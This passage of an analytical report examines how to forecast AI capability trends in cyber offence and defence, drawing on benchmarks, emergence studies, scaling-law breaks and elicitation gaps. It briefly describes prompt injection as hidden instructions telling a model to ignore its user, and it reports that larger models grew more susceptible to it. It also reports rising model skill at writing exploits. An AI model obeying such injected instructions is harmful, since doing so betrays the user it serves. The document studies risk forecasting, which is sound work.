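| Test | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Forecast date for a high score | 95% range for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026, best setup | October 2025 to September 2027 |
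| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026, best setup | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, an expert's score, in December 2026, simple setup | August 2025 to May 2033 |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, somewhat below the higher forecast for January and far above the lower one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for a new technique in which models use more computing power to reason before they answer, so progress might be faster than they forecast.

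The test later proved to be a poor measure at the scores they were forecasting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as little as 84%, below the forecasts of 87% for January and 90% for March. If a policy had set its danger threshold at 90% on this test, a model might have had to guess what the faulty checks would accept to reach it.

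The width of the forecast ranges matters as much as whether the forecasts were right. The 95% range for RE-Bench covers almost eight years. The choice of setup alone moves the forecast date for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified from March 2026 to January 2028.

### From a small sample to wide use

H also depends on how many people use a model. A harmful answer that appears once in a million attempts will probably not appear in a test of a thousand questions, but it will appear when millions of people are asking. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such answers before anyone has seen one.

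The method first estimates the chance that a particular question produces the harmful answer, which is possible even when that chance is tiny. If ten thousand questions each have a 0.01% chance of producing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest chances, so the method forecasts how high those chances will go as the number of questions grows.

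For example, suppose the most effective of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, the most effective of 10,000 should succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow this pattern, which they fit to the ten most effective questions in the test set.

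The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, it was that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

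A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough for a developer deciding how widely to release a finished model. The method doesn't help with the next model, because it extrapolates over the number of questions and keeps the model fixed. It also assumes that later users ask the same sorts of question as the testers did, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. The largest test reached only 90,000 questions, so a forecast for a billion would mean extrapolating by another factor of about 11,000.

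### Trends over calendar time

The simplest way to forecast is to plot the best models' results against the date and extend the line. For computer security, the most useful series is in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026. It tracks the length of the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, so they mostly concern H.

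In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time, going from tasks of length T₀ to tasks of length T₁ takes

d × log₂(T₁/T₀)

Going from 1-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks requires five doublings, which would take 40 months on the first estimate and 23.5 on the second. Three months of new results had brought the predicted date forward by more than a year. Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend implied, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

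AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended too much on any one model. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 20.5 to 25 months for the five doublings. That range is narrow, but the check could only show how well the line fitted models that already existed, and the next two models were well above the line.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks at an 80% success rate. Reaching 8-hour tasks from there takes 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, which would be roughly August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to determine precisely how long a task Mythos Preview could do, and experts had been timed on only a few of them, but a forecast made from Sonnet 4.5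 would still have been more than a year late.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. This keeps results comparable over time, and without the limit the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. An attacker with a larger budget doesn't face the same limit, so the trend describes weaker models than the ones defenders have to worry about.

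METR, a research non-profit, makes similar measurements for software work, using a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper.

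| Trend | Doubling time | Time from 1-hour to 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, security, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 40 months |
| AISI, security, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 23.5 months |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 32 months |
| METR, software, since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 27 months |
| METR, software, since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 21.5 months |
| METR, software, since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 18 months |
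| METR, software, since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 14.6 months |

METR's software estimates range from 14.6 to 32 months depending on the starting year and the tasks. It is also hard to say where the newest model stands today. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The top of that range is about two doublings above the bottom, or six months of progress at the fastest rate in the table. (METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. That is only about one month of progress at the same rate.)

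People who follow these numbers disagree about whether the trend will speed up or slow down. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, says that forecasts only a month old already felt much too conservative. The older trend implied that the best model would handle tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

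*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training on attempts that earn a reward) takes up a large share of compute spending. This is plausible, because an activity that uses 2% of a budget can grow fiftyfold before the budget runs out, but one that uses half of it can only double. METR's current tasks cannot settle the question, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Neither organisation can measure the 32-hour level in the example well, so a reversal there would be hard to locate.

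### Why a general index is steadier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scored GPT-4 at 125.8 for March 2023 and GPT-5 at 150 for August 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it scored that model at 167. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimated recent growth at about 15 points a year. Epoch's estimate with data up to September 2026 was 14. AISI's estimate, by comparison, rose within three months from 1.5 doublings a year to about 2.6 doublings a year.

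Epoch found that growth in the index was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate must have been around 8 points a year. Someone who extended that rate from April 2024 would have expected the best models to reach a certain score in September 2026, but they reached it roughly a year earlier.

Still, a general index should be easier to extrapolate than a single skill, partly for statistical reasons. If the errors on 17 tests are independent and about equally large, the error of the average is about a quarter of the error on one test. Averaging also smooths out sudden improvements. If models acquire ten skills one after another, each almost entirely within a single step of progress, the average score rises by about 10 points per step. A straight line fits that average well, even though the score for each skill jumps from near zero to most of the way to 100.

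The strong correlation between skills also helps. If one general factor accounts for nearly 80% of the differences between models, as Ruan and colleagues found, every test provides some evidence about that factor, whereas far fewer provide evidence about what makes a model unusually good or bad at one skill.

Unfortunately, risk often depends on a specific capability. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, the number of working exploits went from 2 to 181 between models released about two months apart. At 14 or 15 points a year, the index would rise by about 2.5 points in two months. Nobody could have deduced a ninetyfold increase in exploits from a rise of that size.

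AISI's series already averages across tasks within the dangerous field, and its trend still broke, probably because scores on tasks within one field change for the same reasons. The general improvements that Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview's exploit-writing would raise scores on most security tasks at the same time, and averaging cannot cancel out errors that all point in the same direction.

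### From a score to harm and protection

The last step is to turn scores into H and P. The difference between a score on a test of attack and a score on a test of repair is not meaningful, because each score depends on how hard the problems in its test are. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 the best setup would score 66% on Cybench, which tests attack, and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repair. The higher repair score does not show that protection would be ahead. In addition, SWE-bench Verified covers ordinary software faults, few of which would let an attacker in.

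Success in laboratory tests may also be a poor guide to real damage. AISI gave models initial access to two simulated company networks and tested whether they could complete a long attack on each. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and had nobody defending them. AISI says its evidence does not show how these skills would work against defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

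Mistakes in this last step have different consequences. If models improve faster than expected, H and P both arrive early, and the reversal comes sooner but at the same capability level. If the forecaster misjudges how much harm a given skill does, the estimated level is wrong. Errors in the separate curves can also be larger than the difference between them. If H is 50 and P is 48, each with an independent error of about 5, then R is 2 with an error of about 7, and the forecaster can't be sure of its sign.

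The vulnerability model from the previous section shows roughly how much each half of the forecast matters. In that model, the crossing came at 4 times the original effort with 100 flaws and at 19 times with 400. Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies both sides' effort at the same rate as it lengthens the tasks in AISI's trends, though nobody has shown that the two grow together.

| Flaws in the software | Crossing if effort doubles every 8 months | Crossing if effort doubles every 4.7 months |
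|---|---|---|
| 100 | After 16 months | After 9 months |
| 400 | After 34 months | After 20 months |

Even if the trend were known exactly, the two rows would still differ by 11 to 18 months, and only a count of the flaws could close that gap. Both rows also assume that every flaw is repaired. If only 12% are repaired, as in Anthropic's November figures, there is no crossing, so even a perfect forecast of capability could not give a date for one.

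## Do capabilities appear too abruptly to forecast?

A forecaster can extend a trend only after it has begun. Gadre and colleagues, for example, made accurate forecasts but left out tests on which very small models did little better than guessing. Some abilities seem to stay near chance through several increases in scale and then improve suddenly. If H or P depends on such an ability, results from smaller models might not show that a reversal is near.

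Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition and subtraction until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher.

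Language models can gain an ability after a long run of failures. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

As the arithmetic example shows, one family of models can require about five times as much compute as another before the same ability appears. Wei and colleagues warn that better training text can also bring an ability out sooner, so the compute required depends on how developers build a model as well as on the ability.

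### How marking can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the success rate is pⁿ.

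| Success at each step | Complete success, 5 steps | Complete success, 20 steps | Average mistakes in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The average number of mistakes falls steadily as the model improves, but its chance of getting all 20 steps right stays near zero until it gets each step right about 80% of the time, and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the jump look sharper. At 70% per step, a model completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would probably fail every question on a 200-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the smallest did better than chance.

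The three-digit addition example fits this account fairly well. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If the answer has four digits and errors are independent, the per-digit accuracies are 32%, 53% and 95%. The comparison also includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually over that range.

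Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these jumps appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with a rule that uses the probability the model gave each option, its jumps disappeared. They also created a jump in a simple image-copying network by counting a copy as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

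They do not claim that real jumps never happen. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tests, small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while still scoring near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this improvement at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### When only complete success matters

Gradual measures help a forecaster, who can predict the success rate per step, p, from smaller models and then calculate pⁿ, the success rate on a task with n steps. But small errors in p become large errors in pⁿ. If the forecast for p is 95% and could be wrong by 2 points either way, the forecast for a 20-step task runs from 23% to 54%. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, and in real tasks they are not. If p is 80%, a model that notices each failed step and gets one more try at it would complete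 the 20-step task about 44% of the time, up from about 1%.

A developer cannot avoid this problem by choosing a scoring rule that gives partial credit, because the harm itself may be all-or-nothing. An exploit that is 19/20 correct usually does not compromise the browser. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy sometimes has a sharp threshold.

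In Anthropic's Firefox results, the number of working exploits rose from 2 with one model to 181 with another. If, purely for illustration, both models made 500 attempts and every exploit took 20 equally hard steps, that increase would require per-step success to rise from about 76% to 95%. A ninetyfold increase in working exploits could therefore come from a large but much less startling improvement at each step.

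Protection has thresholds too, since a repair either closes a flaw or leaves it open. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a repair takes 5, and a completed attack does three times as much damage as a completed repair prevents. If attackers and defenders use the same model equally often, the risk contribution in units of one repair is

R = 3p²⁰ − p⁵

| Success at each step | Harm, 3p²⁰ | Protection, p⁵ | R |
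|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| 85% | 0.12 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.59 | −0.23 |
| 95% | 1.08 | 0.77 | +0.30 |
| 99% | 2.45 | 0.95 | +1.50 |

The turning point is at about 85% and the crossing point at about 93%, although the underlying skill doesn't change abruptly at either. A forecaster who knew the number of steps and the damage could find both points from a smooth trend in p. But if the attack took 10 steps instead of 20, the crossing point would be at 80%. The forecaster would therefore need to know a good deal about attacks and repairs as well as the model.

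### Jumps that remain under gradual scoring

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved throughout training. They compared the scores with pretraining loss instead of compute, because a small model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one.

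On eight of the 12 tests that Du and colleagues used, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, but none scored clearly above chance on these four tests, so their results alone would have shown no upward trend.

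The researchers rescored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any amount, and the threshold remained. They also used a second gradual measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so a lower score is better. Models' Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four answers a 25% chance. The models had stopped being confident in wrong answers but still could not pick out the right one. So although the early improvement seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, the Brier score can improve smoothly even when the ability itself has a threshold.

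Snell and colleagues also found sudden improvement on MMLU and a common-sense test even with a gradual, probability-based score. So the scoring rule seems to explain many, but not all, of the jumps in the original debate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

A jump can also be both abrupt and predictable. Ice melts suddenly, but at a known temperature. Krakauer and colleagues note that emergence in physics and biology requires only a new and simpler description of how the whole behaves, not a sudden change. Forecasting is difficult because nobody knows the thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues' four tests share one threshold, which is encouraging because the first ability to appear might warn of the others. But the value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenization, and they do not claim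 that larger models will pass further thresholds.

### Forecasting an ability that no model has

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold using only models that had not reached it. They relied on the observation that fine-tuning a weak model on examples of a task lets it beat chance at a higher loss than it otherwise would. More examples shift this point further towards weaker models. It is not clear why, but fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there.

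The method begins with a curve that is flat and then rises:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises after the ability appears. While L is above E, the model only guesses.

The second formula describes how E changes with D, the number of examples used for fine-tuning:

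E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimate the constants k, α and C by experiment. They take copies of a small model saved at different stages of its training, fine-tune them on different numbers of examples, and test each one. They fit both formulas to the scores together, giving more weight to the runs with the fewest examples. Finally, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which is only a handful. This gives a forecast of the loss at which the ability will appear without any fine-tuning.

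Suppose, for example, that α = 1, k = 0.1 and C = 1.7, with logarithms to base 10, and that the best existing model has a loss of 1.90.

| Examples, D | Loss at which the ability appears, E(D) | Can today's models show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.10 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| 300 | 1.95 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.77 | No, this is the forecast |

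The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formulas to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had shown almost no ability on the four tests, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true value. (A nat is a unit of loss; when a model's loss falls by 0.1 nats, it typically gives the right next token about 10% more probability.) The method also produces a distribution of likely values, which peaked near the true value and had a longer tail towards later emergence.

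To find out how early they could have made the forecasts, they removed the most advanced copies and refitted the formulas. The lead is the compute of the first model that showed the ability, divided by the compute of the most advanced model needed for a successful forecast. How much time this lead gives depends on how fast developers increase compute, so the table shows two assumed rates.

| Test | Lead in compute | Lead time if compute grows 4 times a year | Lead time if compute grows 10 times a year |
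|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 4.3 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | 6 months | 3 months |

Developers often increase compute in steps too large for these intervals to be useful. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, the largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, and PaLM used about eight times as much as the largest GPT-3. A developer taking either step could pass the threshold without having trained a model close enough to it for the method to work. A lead measured in compute also doesn't account for improvements made after pretraining, which increasingly drive progress.

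In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear once the loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this without a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same text.

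The APPS forecast does help in judging the success criterion. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a model 4.6 times larger, an error of 0.1 nats could put the threshold at a model size wrong by a factor of roughly two or three. That is about as large as the lead on the two weaker tests. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, but a forecast that barely met the criterion would be of little use to a developer choosing the size of the next model.

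Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their lead falls far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. They also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents that must combine many skills. A further obstacle for dangerous abilities is that the developer needs several hundred good examples of the harmful task. Nobody will have collected examples of an ability they haven't thought of, and Wei and colleagues think the full range of tasks a model can do from a prompt is probably unknown.

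Even so, this is the best evidence that a flat line need not end the forecast. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, using copies of that version's own 3-billion-parameter model. They predicted correctly that it would reach the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first version. (They measured both losses on the same separate collection of text.)

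### The role of chance

All of these forecasts assume that models of the same size, trained in the same way, end up with the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting values and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once most runs succeeded. A researcher who trains only one model of each size will usually see the most common result, and so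 will see a jump.

The two groups remained when error was measured on a continuous scale, so the scoring method alone had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers could do the task, but from three layers on, some runs did it well, long before most did.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. Because repeating full training is expensive, they reset the last part of Qwen2.5 models to random values and retrained the models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which failed to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. All the copies of a model three times larger learned how. This is weaker evidence than full training runs would be, and much of the difference was in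 the answer format rather than knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small public models with many copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model reads a list of numbers that begins to repeat and must continue it. Some of the smaller models learned this early, some late and some never. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

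The researchers traced the change to attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the saved copy from just before it, most of the missing ability appeared, so the main obstacle had been learning which words to use. In separate experiments with artificial data, this was harder to learn from longer inputs, and at the longest length models made no progress in 10,000 steps. A different type of network learned one artificial task about ten times faster, though it did worse on another. A design change could therefore make an ability appear earlier without more compute.

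Both studies used small models and simple tasks, and it is unknown how much chance affects the abilities of the largest models. If it does affect them, a forecast should give the probability of an ability appearing at each scale instead of a single threshold. Suppose models of a certain size have a 30% probability of gaining a dangerous ability. If three developers each train one, the probability that none gains the ability is about a third, and the developers could then conclude that the size is safe. If the probability for each model is only 10% and five developers each train one, there is still a 41% probability that at least one gains the ability.

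### Scores that change direction

Risk reverses only if its trend changes direction, not if it just speeds up. Researchers have measured changes of direction in test scores, but not in risk.

Larger models usually do better, but on some tasks they do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected 11 such tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on six of them began to rise again once the models were large enough. One explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Medium-sized models become good at the easier task and so give the wrong answer, while larger models recognise the real one. A forecaster who extended the decline would have got the direction wrong in all six cases. But the contest selected tasks on which scores were falling, so six in 11 is not an estimate of how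 often trends reverse in general.

The direction of the trend also depended on the prompt, so a developer could find a falling trend or a flat one in the same models. Adding a single worked example made the trend either flat or U-shaped on every task that had shown inverse scaling.

One task in the contest, prompt injection, showed the opposite pattern. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions, such as a request to ignore the user, in text the model is supposed to process. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that models first got better at this task with scale and then got worse. It also describes susceptibility to prompt injection as likely to keep worsening as models grow. This reversal is the measured result closest to a turning point at which more capability starts to increase risk, since results from smaller models had suggested that the problem was going away. But it was a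 score on one task, and nobody measured how much damage the failures would do or compared that damage with any benefit.

Wei and colleagues describe a reversal in the other direction. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions lowered the scores of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, and raised them only at about 10²³. The effect therefore changed sign somewhere within a roughly fourteenfold range of compute. Soon afterwards, another group got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design, so an estimate based on the first family would have been too high for the second.

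Chance can also create a U-shape. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got larger, even though the successful runs kept improving. This can happen when fewer runs succeed. For example, if the share of successful runs drops from 60% to 40% while their average score rises from 70% to 80%, and failed runs score nothing, the overall average falls from 42% to 32%. With only one model of each size, researchers could not distinguish this from a real loss of skill.

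### Why a curve cannot reveal a distant break

The simplest power laws cannot describe any of these curves. As *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out, they have no inflection points, whereas real curves often start flat and only later begin to follow a power law. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a more flexible formula, which joins several power laws smoothly at points called breaks. With one break, it can be written as

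y(x) = a + b × x^(−q) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/s))^(−r × s)

Here y is the model's error and x is compute or another measure of scale. The error falls towards a, and b and q describe the trend before the break. The break is at d, r is how much the slope changes there, and s is how gradual the change is. The formula extrapolated quite accurately in the paper's tests, usually with only a few breaks. But according to the paper, with enough breaks it could fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results proves little by itself.

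When the break is far beyond the data, x is much smaller than d and the last factor is very close to 1. It stays close to 1 if d is doubled or multiplied by a hundred. Curves with these different values of d fit the existing models equally well, so the data cannot determine d. How close a developer must get to the break before it becomes visible depends on s. The table compares a gradual break (s = 1) with a sharp one (s = 0.2), with r = 0.5 in both cases.

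| Compute reached, as a share of the break | Departure from the old trend, gradual break | Departure from the old trend, sharp break |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 29% | 7% |

Even Gadre and colleagues' good forecasts of loss were off by about 0.7%. With errors of that size, a developer could notice the gradual break at a tenth of the compute needed to reach it, but would probably miss the sharp break even at half. Doubling the compute from that halfway point would bring a model to the sharp break, and quadrupling it would take the model well past it.

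## How far can a model's measured capability fall short of its real capability?

Researchers fit these curves to test scores, and a test score shows only what a model did under the conditions of one test. The same model may do more with better tools, more computing time or a little extra training. The elicitation gap, g, is the difference:

real capability = measured capability + g

If measured capability falls short of real capability by g, and risk reverses at a real capability of c*, then it reverses at a measured capability of c* − g. In the invented example from the first section, risk reverses at about level 4.5. A developer whose tests put a model at level 4 would expect it to lower risk by 3 units. If g is 1, the model is really at level 5 and raises risk by 3 units.

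A model can also pass the reversal level after release, without new training. Suppose users get level-4 results at first, and six months later someone publishes software that gets level-5 results from the same model. Risk crosses zero as people adopt that software. A developer who tests only newly trained models would miss the crossing.

How much a model can do depends on who uses it and what they can spend, so there is no single g. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions describes only a test configuration. For estimating risk, "real capability" should mean the most that attackers or defenders with realistic resources could get from the model, including with methods invented while it is still in use.

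### Early estimates of the gap

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many such improvements by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Suppose a technique raises a model's score from p to p*. If the model was trained with C operations, and a model without the technique would need C′ operations to reach p*, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

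| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Having a trained checker pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
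| Scaffolding that lets copies of the model divide up work, keep notes and retry | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a technique that improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute is worth about 14 months of growth, and one that matches a twentyfold increase is worth about 26 months, though only on the tasks where the technique works. The one-time cost was typically less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't place much confidence in any single figure.

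The list is now partly out of date because developers train many models to reason step by step and use tools before testing them. The measured score already includes those gains. New techniques keep arriving, though, so the gap does not close permanently. Davidson and colleagues also note that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, so the gap may be wider in a small model's larger successor.

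### Scaffolding

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. A harness is the software that connects the model to the games.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to replace the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare scores at the same setting.

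| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap ranges from 36 to 80 points, depending on a setting that barely affects scores with the second harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. At the high setting, the Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000 and the Standard run about $41,000. A tester who relied on the Standard run could therefore have paid about twice as much and still underestimated the model's capability by about half.

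In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its earliest moves once the record of the game grew too long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away low scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

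OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, so ordinary users may have had a more capable system than the official score indicated. ARC Prize reasonably chose a common harness to compare companies fairly. But such a test can be a poor test of danger, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

### Computing time

A model can also do more if it has longer to work. AISI's cyber tests, which found that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the earlier rate.

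The gap also grew as models improved. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the lower limit still gave one doubling every 4.7 months, the higher limit would give one every 2.9 months. That difference would greatly change a forecast of when risk reverses if, for example, it reverses when models can complete 32-hour tasks.

| Basis of the forecast | Today's task length | Doubling time | Time to 32 hours |
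|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| Corrected for today's gap | 14 hours | 4.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Corrected for today's gap and its growth | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 3.5 months |

These figures are rough, and the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation because it is longer than any task in AISI's May series. But if g grows with capability, adding a fixed allowance to every score still produces a forecast that is too late.

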